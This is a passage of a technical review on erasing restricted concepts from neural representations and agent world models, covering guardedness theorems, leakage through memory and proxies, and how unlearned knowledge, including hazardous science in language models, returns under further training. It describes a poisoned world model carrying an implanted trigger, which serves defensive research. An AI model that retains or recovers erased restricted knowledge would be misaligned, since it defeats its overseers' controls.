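A nonlinear eraser may move a state to a place where no real input would put it, and parts of the model trained on real states may then behave unpredictably. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to keep edited states within the region that natural inputs occupy, which they model as a curved surface, or manifold. The method repeats these steps:

1. Train a neural probe for c, and find the direction in which a small move changes its prediction fastest at each state.
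2. Look up the state's nearest neighbours among the unedited states, and estimate the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
4. Reduce the state's component along the result, without moving it further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE trains a new probe every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another. The fullest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that removes the largest differences between the groups' covariances. Avitan and colleagues ran tests in 119 text and image settings and report that MANCE++ beats Obliviator when both must stay within the same limits on damage to other concepts.

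MANCE also keeps the state's original number of dimensions, which Obliviator doesn't guarantee, so an edited state can go back into the model. But it removes only what its successive probes detect, and it has no term that measures independence. The manifold constraint could also hinder removal if the +1 and −1 samples lie on separate surfaces, because moving states along those surfaces won't bring the groups together.

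### Rebuilding the state from z and c

Simai and colleagues object to using HSIC to decide what to preserve because its value depends on the kernel and on the scale of z. Multiplying z by a constant doesn't change mutual information. They use HSIC only for erasure and replace the preservation terms with a decoder.

Let x be the original state. An encoder computes z = e(x), a decoder rebuilds the state as d(z, c), and training minimises

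average of ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ·HSIC(z, c).

The decoder receives c separately, so z doesn't have to encode it. In the main experiments, z is a vector of 512 numbers, and training needs neither an adversary nor task labels. Normalising z prevents the encoder from lowering HSIC just by shrinking its output.

Their main theorem covers the ideal case, where the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of c. In that case, z has perfect nonlinear guardedness, so no other deterministic encoding independent of c keeps more information about x.

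The proof is short. Because the encoder computes z from x alone, I(x; z) equals I(x, c; z), which the chain rule splits into I(c; z) + I(x; z | c). Independence makes the first term zero, so

I(x; z) = H(x | c) − H(x | z, c).

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. The remaining value, H(x | c), is the most that any encoding independent of c can reach.

The heating example meets both conditions if the encoder outputs z = x₁. The action is independent of c, and the decoder can compute x₂ as z·c. The encoder keeps 1 of the 2 bits in the original state, which is the maximum.

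If the permitted content u is independent of c, as the framework assumes, a suitable encoder exists, because it could output u. Without that independence, the two conditions can conflict. Suppose the state is (u, c), and dense samples make up 80% of the +1 group but 50% of the −1 group. Perfect reconstruction requires z to take different values for dense and light samples within each group. These values then split 80–20 in one group and 50–50 in the other, so z reveals something about c.

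Even when both conditions hold, z may not contain the information the designer wanted. Suppose instead that density u and the concept c are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree in 80% of samples. The encoding z = u·c is independent of c, and the decoder can recover u as z·c, so z is perfectly guarded. But z records only whether u and c agree. It is also independent of u, so a policy that receives z alone learns nothing about density. In the theorem, this agreement is the permitted content, because density itself isn't independent of c.

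### How close training gets

Simai and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't show that training will reach perfect reconstruction or independence. Training uses a finite sample and may stop at a poor solution. The evidence that training gets close comes mainly from biographies, where they compared methods at approximately the following levels of leakage. The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels.

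| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing the majority gender gives 53.7% accuracy. The autoencoder's advantage on BERT is large, especially since it didn't use profession labels. The LLaMA result shows weaker erasure, because gender accuracy was still 9 points above that baseline, so the 81% profession accuracy was measured with some gender information still present.

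For every method, Simai and colleagues trained five versions and reported the one with the best trade-off, so the figures are better than a typical run would give. Other types of probe recovered gender from BERT encodings of biographies with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, close to the main result. On a tweet dataset where chance was 50.1%, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, but a simple nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%.

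The most direct check of independence was a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels many times and checks whether HSIC is unusually high with the real labels. If z were independent of c, about 1 test in 20 would reject independence by chance. On two tweet datasets, none of the 20 tests rejected it with 1,000 examples each. With 5,000 examples each, 13 of 20 rejected it on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67, so the remaining dependence was small, but training hadn't met the theorem's conditions. A curious agent may collect far more than 5,000 states, which would make a weak signal easier to learn.

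In the simulations of dependence between u and c, c was related to one of three permitted variables. Probes for c stayed at chance no matter how strong the relation was. The other two variables remained almost perfectly recoverable, so the information lost was mostly about the related variable.

### Limits on perfect erasure

Some of that loss is unavoidable for any method. If z is independent of c, then for any permitted variable u,

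I(u; z) ≤ I(u, c; z) = I(u; z | c) ≤ H(u | c).

In the example where density and c agree in 80% of samples, H(u | c) is 0.72 bits. Density has 1 bit of entropy, so perfectly erasing c removes at least 0.28 bits of information about density.

The actual loss can be larger. In this example, a deterministic encoder whose output is independent of c loses all information about density, but a randomized encoder can keep some. Suppose it outputs the true density whenever density and c disagree. When they agree, it outputs the true density a quarter of the time and "unknown" otherwise. For either value of c, it then outputs "dense" for 20% of samples, "light" for 20% and "unknown" for 60%, so the output is independent of c yet carries 0.4 bits of information about density.

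This encoder only works if the designer knows the 80% figure. If the true rate of agreement were 70%, it would output "dense" for 17.5% of +1 samples and 30% of −1 samples, which leaks c. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information can survive perfect erasure and what the data and the eraser must be like to achieve it. Its erasure function guarantees perfect erasure, but it also requires knowing the distribution of the representations over a finite set of values, which is hard to estimate from few samples.

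In *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training for language models can remove harmful concepts without losing useful abilities in linear settings, but not in the general nonlinear case. This need not contradict the autoencoder theorem, which assumes that the permitted content is independent of the concept. They make linear erasure more effective by retraining the model on examples of identifying the unsafe concept and then deciding how to respond. Like the DeepSeek result, this suggests that changing the representation first could make erasure less damaging.

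### What changes in a world model

These experiments erased concepts from text and image representations. What follows about world models is inference, except where it describes a published result.

As with LEACE, a new policy can make an erased state leak. In the heating example, the encoder could output the direction of the reading, z = x₂, instead of the action, x₁. If the agent heats half the samples, x₂ is independent of c and the decoder can compute x₁ as z·c, so this encoder also meets the theorem's conditions. But if the agent later heats 80% of the samples, x₂ equals c in 80% of them, so z leaks c. An encoder that outputs x₁ would remain safe as long as the agent doesn't choose actions based on c.

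Training on data from a single random policy does not favour the safe encoder. A designer could collect data under several policies and penalise dependence on c separately within each. In this example, a policy that heats 60% of samples would be enough to rule out x₂.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Akbari and colleagues, who skewed the mix of dialects among happy and sad tweets, as in the INLP experiment. Erasure did more damage as the skew increased, which they attribute to biased estimates of HSIC. However, the skew also makes dialect and sentiment dependent in the sample, so some of the extra damage would remain even with perfect estimates. The test also covers only skewed training data, not a distribution that shifts after erasure.

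Independence is harder to measure in sequences. In the coin-flip example, HSIC is zero for each latent separately, so the penalty would have to cover the recurrent state or several latents together. Estimating dependence in a longer vector usually takes more data. Simai and colleagues used batches of 16,384 texts. A batch with as many latent states might come from only a few hundred physical samples and contain much less independent evidence about c. A permutation test would also have to shuffle labels between whole samples, because states from one sample share the same c.

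The erased state also has to work as input to the rest of the model. A designer could decode every z with the same label, such as c = −1, to get a vector of the original size. The result depends only on z, so it contains no more information about c than z does. But the decoder's errors may build up when the model runs for many steps.

Simai and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when steering the language model Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic text. At each generation step, they replaced its final hidden state with one decoded under the non-toxic label. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the label caused similar damage, so they attribute it to reconstruction error. Using a larger code of 2,048 numbers and training on more positions in each prompt brought perplexity down to 10.9.

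Keeping the original state and adding only the difference between its toxic and non-toxic reconstructions produced more fluent text. But the original state remains in the sum, so the guardedness theorem doesn't apply. For a world model, a cleaner option may be to train with the conditional decoder from the start and apply the penalty to the full state sₜ. The policy and the reward head would then learn from erased states, and only the decoder would need labels for c.

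## How the concept returns through prediction, memory and correlated features

When c affects what the instrument will show next, keeping c in the latent state lowers the prediction loss. In a simple case, a short calculation gives the exact reduction.

### How heavy the penalty must be

Suppose the next reading is

y = u + 2c + noise,

where u is the sample's density, c is +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of u, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the latent state contains u and c, the best prediction is u + 2c, and its mean squared error is the variance of the noise, 0.01. If the state contains only u, the best prediction is u, and the error is 2² + 0.01 = 4.01. Dropping c therefore costs 4.

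Now add an adversary with gradient reversal, so that the encoder minimises the prediction error minus λ times the adversary's loss. If the adversary predicts as well as possible, its loss is 0 when the state reveals c and ln 2, or 0.693, when the state contains nothing about c. The encoder's total loss is then:

- 0.01 if c is fully readable;
- 4.01 − 0.693λ if c is completely absent.

Removal gives the lower total only if λ is above 4/0.693 = 5.77.

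The encoder can also leak c partially, which raises the requirement. Suppose the state holds a noisy copy of c that is wrong with probability e. The best prediction now uses ±(1 − 2e) in place of c, and the total loss is

0.01 + 16e(1 − e) − λh(e),

where h(e) is the entropy of the error in nats. At λ = 7, the lowest total is −0.93, at e = 0.21, compared with −0.84 for complete removal. A designer who chose 7 because it was above 5.77 would therefore still get a state from which a probe could read c with 79% accuracy.

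Complete removal gives the lowest total only when λ is at least 8. Let m be the average value of c among samples that share a latent state. Information that gives an average of m reduces the squared error by 4m². It also lowers the adversary's loss by at least m²/2, and by almost exactly that when m is small, so the penalty is at least λm²/2. The penalty outweighs the benefit for every m only if λ/2 is at least 4. If c shifts the reading by b in either direction, the two thresholds are 1.44b² and 2b².

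These thresholds depend on the scale and type of the prediction loss. Recording the reading in units one tenth the size multiplies squared errors by 100, so the thresholds become 577 and 800. Summing the errors on 50 such readings multiplies the thresholds by 50, while averaging the errors leaves them unchanged. If the model instead outputs a full probability distribution and training scores the log probability of the actual reading, a model without c can put half its probability near u + 2 and half near u − 2. Not knowing c then raises the loss by only about 0.693, and both thresholds fall to about 1. A value of λ from one paper is therefore a poor guide for a model with a different loss.

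A real adversary is weaker than the ideal one in this calculation, so λ would usually have to be higher.

Simai and colleagues' conditional decoder avoids much of this conflict. It can predict y with an error of 0.01 whether or not the latent state contains c, so any positive λ favors removing c. But other parts of the world model may still benefit from c.

### Which losses pull the concept back

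In DreamerV3, training the reward head encourages the model to keep c only if c affects the reward, and training the continuation head does so only if c affects when an episode ends. Dreamer's loss for making the encoder more predictable does little to keep c out of memory. When a scan first reveals c, the recurrent state could not have predicted it, which adds a penalty of at most 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069. This penalty disappears once the recurrent state holds c, because the transition predictor can then predict c in later latents.

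In latent prediction, unlike in reconstruction, the encoder also produces the targets. If it removes c from every embedding, the predictor no longer has to predict c.

Shi and colleagues prove a result of this kind for actions. When the encoder merges the visibly different outcomes of two actions from the same state, latent prediction can still be exact, but a network that infers the action from the embeddings before and after it can't tell the two actions apart. If the agent takes action a₁ with probability p and a₂ otherwise, the network's best answer is the average action, pa₁ + (1 − p)a₂, which has a mean squared error of

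p(1 − p)‖a₁ − a₂‖²/d,

where d is the number of action coordinates. If the actions are the numbers +1 and −1 and are equally likely, the error is 1. A larger network can't reduce it, because the embeddings no longer contain the answer.

They also show that, for any distribution of transitions, the extra error is the average squared difference between the best estimate of the action from the raw observations and the best estimate from the embeddings, divided by d. Action prediction therefore penalises embeddings only for losing information that the observations contained about the action. If two actions produce outcomes that look identical, merging those outcomes adds no error.

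Shi and colleagues' experiments support the idea that action prediction changes what the encoder keeps. In the block-pushing task, new probes recovered actions from pairs of frozen embeddings with an R² of 0.799 when the encoder had been trained with the action loss, and 0.251 when it hadn't. Planning success fell from 75.5% to 21.1% when they stopped this loss from updating the encoder, and to 9.4% when they shuffled the action labels. They didn't measure directly whether the trained models merged different outcomes, so the merging described in the proposition is a possible cause of the poor planning, but how much it contributed is unknown.

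Applying the result to a restricted concept is an inference. In the earlier case, one reagent produces c = +1 and the other c = −1. If they have no other visible effect, the model codes them as +1 and −1, and the agent uses them equally often, then removing c raises the action-prediction error from 0 to 1. With a weight of 1 on that error, removal beats full leakage once λ is above 1.44, and complete removal becomes the best option at λ = 2. The designer could instead leave out the action loss, or give the action predictor the label for c separately, as in the conditional decoder.

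Latent prediction doesn't reliably remove c, even without an action loss. In Shi and colleagues' models, probes could still recover the scene's visual appearance, although appearance had no effect on how the objects moved.

Latent prediction can also bring c back if c affects a permitted feature, even when c itself has been removed from the targets. Suppose heating raises the density of +1 samples by one unit and lowers the density of −1 samples by the same amount. If the embeddings are meant to keep density, predicting the next embedding requires c. A predictor without c would have a mean squared error of 1 on the new density.

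### Weak signals that add up

A majority vote over 25 states raised the earlier probe's accuracy from 60% to about 85%, assuming its errors were independent once c was fixed. Over 101 states, the same vote is right about 98% of the time, because the probe is right on 60.6 states on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9, and a majority requires only 51.

A recurrent state can keep a similar tally. Each guess raises or lowers the log-odds of c = +1 by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the network only needs to keep a running total. In the earlier example, a state that has combined 101 guesses can predict y with a squared error of about 0.27, down from 4.01 without them.

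An adversary that receives one latent at a time barely penalises the encoder for leaking a little of the concept at each step. A latent that allows 60% accuracy reduces the adversary's loss from 0.693 to 0.673, so the encoder's penalty is only 0.02λ. At λ = 10, which removed the concept completely in the single-state example, the penalty is 0.2 per step, while the benefit grows to about 3.7 by the last step. An adversary that also receives the recurrent state could penalise the accumulated information.

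Correlated errors reduce the gain. In the extreme case, where the same scratch on a sample causes the same error in every scan, accuracy stays at 60%.

Majority voting can also miss information. Suppose half the samples are dense, and the probe is right on 90% of states from dense samples and 30% of states from light ones. Its average is still 60%. Over 101 states, the majority is right for almost every dense sample and wrong for almost every light one, so voting gets only about half the samples right. But the share of states on which the probe guesses +1 reveals much more:

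| Sample | Expected share of +1 guesses |
|---|---|
| Dense, c = +1 | 90% |
| Light, c = −1 | 70% |
| Light, c = +1 | 30% |
| Dense, c = −1 | 10% |

With 101 independent guesses per sample, a classifier trained on these shares would recover c more than 99% of the time. A leakage test should therefore train a probe on whole sequences or on the final recurrent state. The sequences should be as long as those the agent will experience, because a signal that is negligible after 10 scans may be clear after 100, and a curious agent may scan the same sample many times.

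### Memory that the eraser doesn't reach

If the designer erases c only from each new latent zₜ, the copy in the recurrent state can persist for many steps. Suppose one coordinate of memory keeps 90% of its previous value at each step and equals c when erasure begins. After 20 steps, it has shrunk to 0.12c, but without noise its sign still gives c exactly. DreamerV3's encoder receives the memory along with the new reading, so the encoder can also put c back into the next latent before the eraser runs.

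He and Zhang recomputed the hidden states that followed each corrupted time step because the memory was contaminated. A reward head or transition predictor refitted to the old states would learn from inputs that a corrected model no longer produces.

Their method, ADE, edits the model in stages and recomputes the hidden states between them:

1. It edits the layer through which zₜ and the action enter the recurrent network, to block the directions associated with the corruption.
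2. It runs the affected segments again from the last clean point and uses the new states to edit the encoder.
3. It repeats the run and makes a second edit to the encoder, this time to the part that handles the observation.
4. After a third run, it edits the recurrent connections, weakening up to three directions in which the affected segments vary unusually strongly.
5. A fourth run supplies the states for editing the decoder, the transition predictor and the reward head.

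During these runs, the encoder outputs the mean of its distribution instead of a random sample.

In one test, He and Zhang added 2,000 short segments to a million ordinary transitions for each simulated robot. Each segment contained a trigger, which was a state six standard deviations from normal. In half of the segments, a particular action after the trigger reversed the robot's velocity and lowered the reward, while the other half kept the normal dynamics. The velocity-flip rate is the share of 64 test starts at which the model predicts that the action will send the robot in the wrong direction.

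In another test, they added 100,000 transitions in which the robot had twice its normal mass, then tried to make the model forget the heavier robot. The score is the prediction error with the heavier robot minus the error with the normal one, divided by the sum of the two errors. A higher score means the model predicts the heavier robot worse relative to the normal one. The clean reference is a model trained from the start without the added data. All figures are averages over three runs on the original Dreamer.

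| Test | Robot | Before ADE | After ADE | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-flip rate | HalfCheetah | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Velocity-flip rate | Walker2d | 0.906 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| Velocity-flip rate | Hopper | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mass score | HalfCheetah | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Mass score | Walker2d | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Mass score | Hopper | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

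ADE essentially matched the clean reference on velocity flips. On Walker2d, the gap was about one extra error in 192 test starts. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data also reduced the flip rate to zero on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and to 0.073 on Walker2d, but it damaged planning more than ADE did. On HalfCheetah, a score for how well the model ranked possible action sequences was 0.61 after ADE and 0.37 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.67 for the clean reference.

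The mass results are probably more informative for the laboratory than the trigger results. c is present throughout an experiment and affects ordinary readings, much as mass affects ordinary movement, whereas the trigger was a brief event far outside the normal data. ADE came close to the clean reference on HalfCheetah's mass score but not on the other two. In a single run on DreamerV3 with Hopper, ADE eliminated the velocity flips but raised the mass score only from −0.17 to 0.00, compared with 0.46 for the clean reference.

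The ablations on Hopper suggest that information about the trigger and the mass reached the model's predictions in different ways. Without the edits to the input layer, the encoder and the decoder, the velocity-flip rate returned to 1.000. Without the edit to the recurrent connections, the trigger stayed blocked, but the mass score fell from 0.33 to 0.01. A property that lasts for the whole episode, such as mass, may therefore require changes to the recurrent network, even if the designer has already edited its inputs.

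These measures describe the model's predictions, so they don't show whether a new classifier could still use hₜ to detect the trigger or the extra mass. They also don't show whether the removed dynamics would return if the world model were trained further. He and Zhang trained policies on the edited model's imagined rollouts for 300 steps but kept the world model frozen.

### Permitted features that reveal the concept

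A proxy is a permitted feature that helps predict c. If density and c agree in 80% of samples, a model can predict c from density alone with 80% accuracy. Suppose the world model also has to predict a second reading, equal to 2c plus the same noise as before. Its squared error would be 4.01 without any information about c, but 2.57 if it used density. The model can therefore get more than a third of the reduction in error that knowing c would bring from a feature the designer meant to keep.

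Several weak proxies can together predict c as well as one strong proxy. If three features each agree with c in 80% of samples, and their errors are independent given c, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. With five such features, accuracy rises to about 94%. A restricted area of science may have many such features, and reviewers who consider them one at a time could underestimate how much they reveal together.

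The designer has to decide whether inferring the restricted concept c from the permitted features u counts as leakage. If it does, the latent state s must be independent of c, which requires removing some permitted information. If it doesn't, s leaks only when it reveals anything about c beyond what u reveals. The conditional mutual information I(c; s | u) measures this extra information.

A tester can estimate how much the latent state adds about the restricted concept c by training one probe on the permitted features alone and another on those features plus the latent state. If the first is 80% accurate and the second 88%, the state adds information about c. Both probes should be equally powerful, or the difference may come from the probes themselves. The first should also receive the full history of permitted measurements, since a change between two readings can reveal c when neither reading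 does alone.

Old training data can introduce another proxy. Suppose an earlier policy had access to c and heated 90% of +1 samples but 10% of −1 samples. In the recorded data, whether a sample was heated predicts c with 90% accuracy. A new world model trained on these recordings can infer c from the actions even if the scans contain no trace of it. Collecting new data with a policy that doesn't depend on c would remove this clue, but not the effects of c on the samples themselves.

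### What a capable policy reveals

A policy can also contain knowledge about the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions, an outsider can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities by giving an agent different goals and recording its actions, without access to its weights or internal states.

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the outsider wants to know how often heating a certain kind of sample makes its density rise. One goal is to press a red button first and then have the density rise at most 70 times in 100 heatings. The other is to press a blue button first and then have it rise more than 70 times. A capable agent presses the button for the goal it is more likely to achieve. The outsider repeats this with other cut-offs and estimates the probability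 from where the agent switches buttons. If it switches at about 70, the probability is about 0.7.

The theorem requires an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and probabilities that don't change over time. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must observe the state fully. The agent must also choose its actions deterministically and be able to pursue goals with up to n steps, where n is greater than 1. For each such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

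√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.075 at n = 100 and 0.024 at n = 1,000. So an agent that fails fairly often can still reveal the probabilities accurately, if it can handle long enough goals.

The bound is much less informative for rare transitions. With P = 0.001, n = 100 and the same δ, the error could be almost five times the true probability. Richens and colleagues also show that nothing can be recovered from an agent's policy if the agent is only guaranteed to do well on goals it must reach in the next step.

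A simplified version of the method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent learned to handle longer goals, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This happened even though the agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the agent's success rate.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the other assumptions. It extends the result to agents that act at random, provided δ is below one half. At δ = 0.5, an agent could choose between the two buttons by flipping a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent can't observe the full state, as long as the goals refer to the true state. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the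 underlying environment. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent could satisfy every achievable goal about its observations without knowing how the states change.

Neither paper covers erasure, so what follows is inference. The theorem doesn't imply that every capable laboratory agent must know c. Recovering a particular transition requires an agent that does well on goals involving it. An agent could be good at permitted tasks that don't depend on c and know nothing about how +1 samples behave.

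The difficulty arises when permitted tasks depend on c. Suppose heating raises density in 90% of +1 samples but only 10% of −1 samples, and cooling does the reverse. The agent's goal is to raise a sample's density on the first attempt. It can succeed 90% of the time if it knows c, but only half the time if it doesn't, which corresponds to δ = 0.44. The designer has to accept the lower success rate or let the agent have the information.

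If the agent gets a second attempt, it can draw that information from memory. After it heats a sample once, the direction of the density change predicts c with 90% accuracy. The agent only needs to remember a permitted action and a permitted measurement to choose better next time. To prevent this, the designer would have to restrict what the recurrent state can store about ordinary experiments.

A policy trained before erasure may also retain information about c that the designer has removed from the world model. Even if it now receives only erased states, its weights may still encode how +1 and −1 samples respond to heating, and carefully chosen goals could reveal this. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Even so, a designer who wants to remove the knowledge itself has a reason to replace the old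 policy as well as edit the world model.

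## Relearning when training continues

He and Zhang froze their world model after removing the trigger and the extra mass. An exploring agent would normally keep training its model on new experience, and an erased concept can return during that training. In the laboratory, a probe that scored 50% just after erasure might score 90% a week later. That rise could mean the model recovered its earlier knowledge of c, or that it learned c from the new readings as any model would.

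### Three ways the concept can come back

Suppose the designer fits a projection once and keeps it fixed while the encoder continues training. The projection deletes one direction of the latent state, but the encoder's earlier layers still compute c. Because c improves predictions, training will tend to connect that feature to a direction the projection doesn't delete.

A model with three weights in series shows how large this head start can be. The weight g measures how strongly a hidden feature tracks c, k connects that feature to an undeleted coordinate of the latent state, and w connects the coordinate to the prediction. As in the earlier example, c shifts the next reading by 2 in either direction, so the squared error due to c is (2 − wkg)². In the erased model, g is still 1 and the other two weights start at 0.01. In a model that never learned c, all three start at 0.01. Under continuous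 gradient descent, the erased model recovers half of the missing shift about 22 times as fast as the model that never learned c. If the small weights start at 0.1 instead of 0.01, it is only about 4 times as fast.

A designer might instead train the encoder against an adversary and later switch the adversary off, perhaps because the new samples aren't labeled for c. This removes the penalty on encoding c, while the prediction loss still rewards it. The encoder may not have much to relearn, since new classifiers can often recover a concept that the training adversary no longer detects. Probing the frozen states before training resumes would show how much of c remained.

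A model that has kept nothing about c can also learn it from new observations. The instrument readings depend on c, so a flexible enough model will learn it from enough samples. Better erasure can't prevent this, because the knowledge comes from the samples and not from the old weights.

### A control that never learned the concept

A rising probe score looks the same in all three cases. To tell new learning from a head start, the designer needs a never-trained control, which is a model with the same architecture, trained from the start without the restricted concept. The designer then trains the erased model and the control on the same new data and counts how many steps each needs to reach the same level of performance on c. The saving is

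1 − (steps for the erased model) / (steps for the control).

The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Steps to recover c | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on behind a fixed projection | 200 | 90% |
| Adversary switched off | 400 | 80% |
| Erasure that left nothing behind | 2,000 | 0% |
| Never-trained control | 2,000 | – |

A recovery time of 200 steps would be hard to interpret without the last row, because any model might learn an easy concept in 200 steps. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, raise this objection to relearning time as a test. They also note that it can mislead when a method is designed to slow down fine-tuning, since slow recovery then doesn't show that the information is gone.

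The control has to be about as good as the erased model at everything else, or the saving will partly reflect general skill. Both models should also train on the same recorded experience, because if each agent collected its own data, one might happen to run more informative experiments.

The error in predicting what happens when the agent heats a +1 sample would be a better measure of recovery than a probe for c. A model trained only on samples with c = −1 may still give +1 samples different latent states, so a probe could detect c before the control has learned how those samples behave.

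### Matching outputs, different weights

The clearest experiment with such a control comes from language models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and Korean was the knowledge to remove. Their control had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. In a second setting, the models learned arithmetic, and the knowledge to remove was multiplication and division.

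They then trained two students, the original model and a randomly initialised one, to reproduce the control's outputs on both kinds of data. The difference between each student's outputs and the control's fell almost to zero, so by their outputs alone both had unlearned the material about as well as possible.

Lee and colleagues next trained all three models on the removed material for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that started from the original model relearned the material much faster than the control at every learning rate, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the same speed as the control. The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference most likely came from what the original model's weights still contained.

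The language control had trained on half as many tokens as the original model, which could have made it slower to learn in general. But in the arithmetic setting, Lee and colleagues replaced the missing examples with more English text, trained both models for 1,000 steps, and found the same pattern.

This is a serious problem for any test that examines only a world model's predictions or latent states. Deeb and Roger similarly note that probes can fail to find knowledge in an unlearned language model's activations even when other methods can still recover it.

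Behaviours can leave a similar trace after ordinary fine-tuning has weakened them. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained language models towards a behaviour, weakened it with other training, and then trained them towards it again. In experiments on safety, misalignment and sentiment, the models acquired the behaviour faster the second time. The study compares each model with its own first round of training, which is a weaker baseline than a separate control because the model has had more training overall by the second round.

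### Moving back along the direction of erasure

Leftover knowledge is hard to locate in a large language model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks small enough to inspect. Each network had two layers and learned a logical formula made of several clauses, such as "x₆, x₁₅, x₁₁ and x₁₀ are all true". It had to output "yes" if at least one clause was satisfied. After training, the first layer's weights show which variables belong to which clause, so a researcher can check directly whether the network still encodes a given clause.

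They tried to remove one or two clauses from each network in three ways:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the target clause.
- The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on the target clause, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction.
- Distillation trains a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the original on data without the target clause.

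Each method was tuned until the network never recognised the target clause but still recognised the others. Training then resumed on different kinds of data. The table gives the median number of epochs before the network again recognised at least 80% of cases of the target clause. The figure in brackets is the share of runs that did not reach 80% within 60 epochs.

| Removal method | New data: target clause only | New data: all clauses | New data: other clauses only |
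|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 (0%) | 9 (0%) | 37 (54%) |
| Task vector | 10 (0%) | 10 (0%) | 14 (17%) |
| Distillation | 17 (0%) | – (100%) | – (100%) |

Surprisingly, training on other clauses often brought back a clause that appeared nowhere in the new data (last column), even though the clauses in these formulas shared no variables. When clauses did share variables, networks recovered the missing clause faster, and every network edited with the task-vector method recovered it.

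Gradient ascent and the task-vector method had barely changed the direction of the weights that encode the clause. The average cosine distance from the original was at most 0.017, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular. For the distilled networks it was about 1.

Kodama and colleagues tested whether the recovery came from random changes to the weights, which could be enough to undo a shallow edit, or from the new training reversing the change made by erasure. They measured how much of each weight change lay parallel to the erasure change. After task-vector removal and training on unrelated clauses, the parallel share was between 0.96 and 1.00. A change in a random direction would have averaged about 0.42 for a clause of four variables and less for a longer one. They concluded that random drift doesn't explain the recovery well.

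The evidence for a directed return is good but incomplete. The measure doesn't distinguish moving back from moving further in the direction of erasure, although the recovered clause suggests the weights moved back. A high parallel share could also arise without any specific tendency to reverse the erasure. The variables in a clause play the same role, so any update that strengthens or weakens a neuron's response to the whole clause would change their weights by similar amounts, as erasure probably did.

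Kodama and colleagues didn't train a separate control, but the distilled network is close to one, since it started from random weights and its data left out the target clause. With that network as the control, the saving when training on the target clause is 59% for gradient ascent and 41% for the task-vector method.

The distilled network also shows why slow relearning needs careful interpretation, since a network that has become bad at learning new things would score well on a relearning test too. It learned the target clause in 17 epochs when trained on that clause alone, but did not learn it within 60 epochs when the data included all the clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its weights had settled into an encoding of the other clauses with little room for another.

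### Which new data bring it back

An agent that avoids +1 samples will still gather plenty of other data, so it matters which kinds of data revive a removed concept. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR partly to measure this. They removed knowledge from language models, then trained the models on harmless text that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. Some of the text was closely related to the removed subject, some was only loosely related, and the rest was "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler used in page layouts.

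The scores below are for models that had unlearned by gradient ascent. They measure how much of the original model's answer reappears, in the same order, in the new answer.

| Removed subject | After unlearning | After related text | After loosely related text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous science | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

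Hu and colleagues concluded that recovery increases with the relevance of the new text. They also reported that every kind of text improved the score, but in their own results for famous people, filler lowered it for all three unlearning methods they tested.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion about relevance. The sets of text in BLUR differed in size, and each model trained on its whole set once, so the larger sets produced more weight updates. Yoon and colleagues reran the comparison with the same number of steps for every set and recorded the best score at any step. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other two sets. Using the best score suits a worst-case test, but it can also make random fluctuations look like recovery.

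Researchers suspected that the form of the new text mattered more than its subject. To test this, they used 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a model forget ten of the authors, then tested whether it could still answer questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on this date?" One set of new data contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions in the same form as the test, asking for full names, but about authors the model was supposed to remember.

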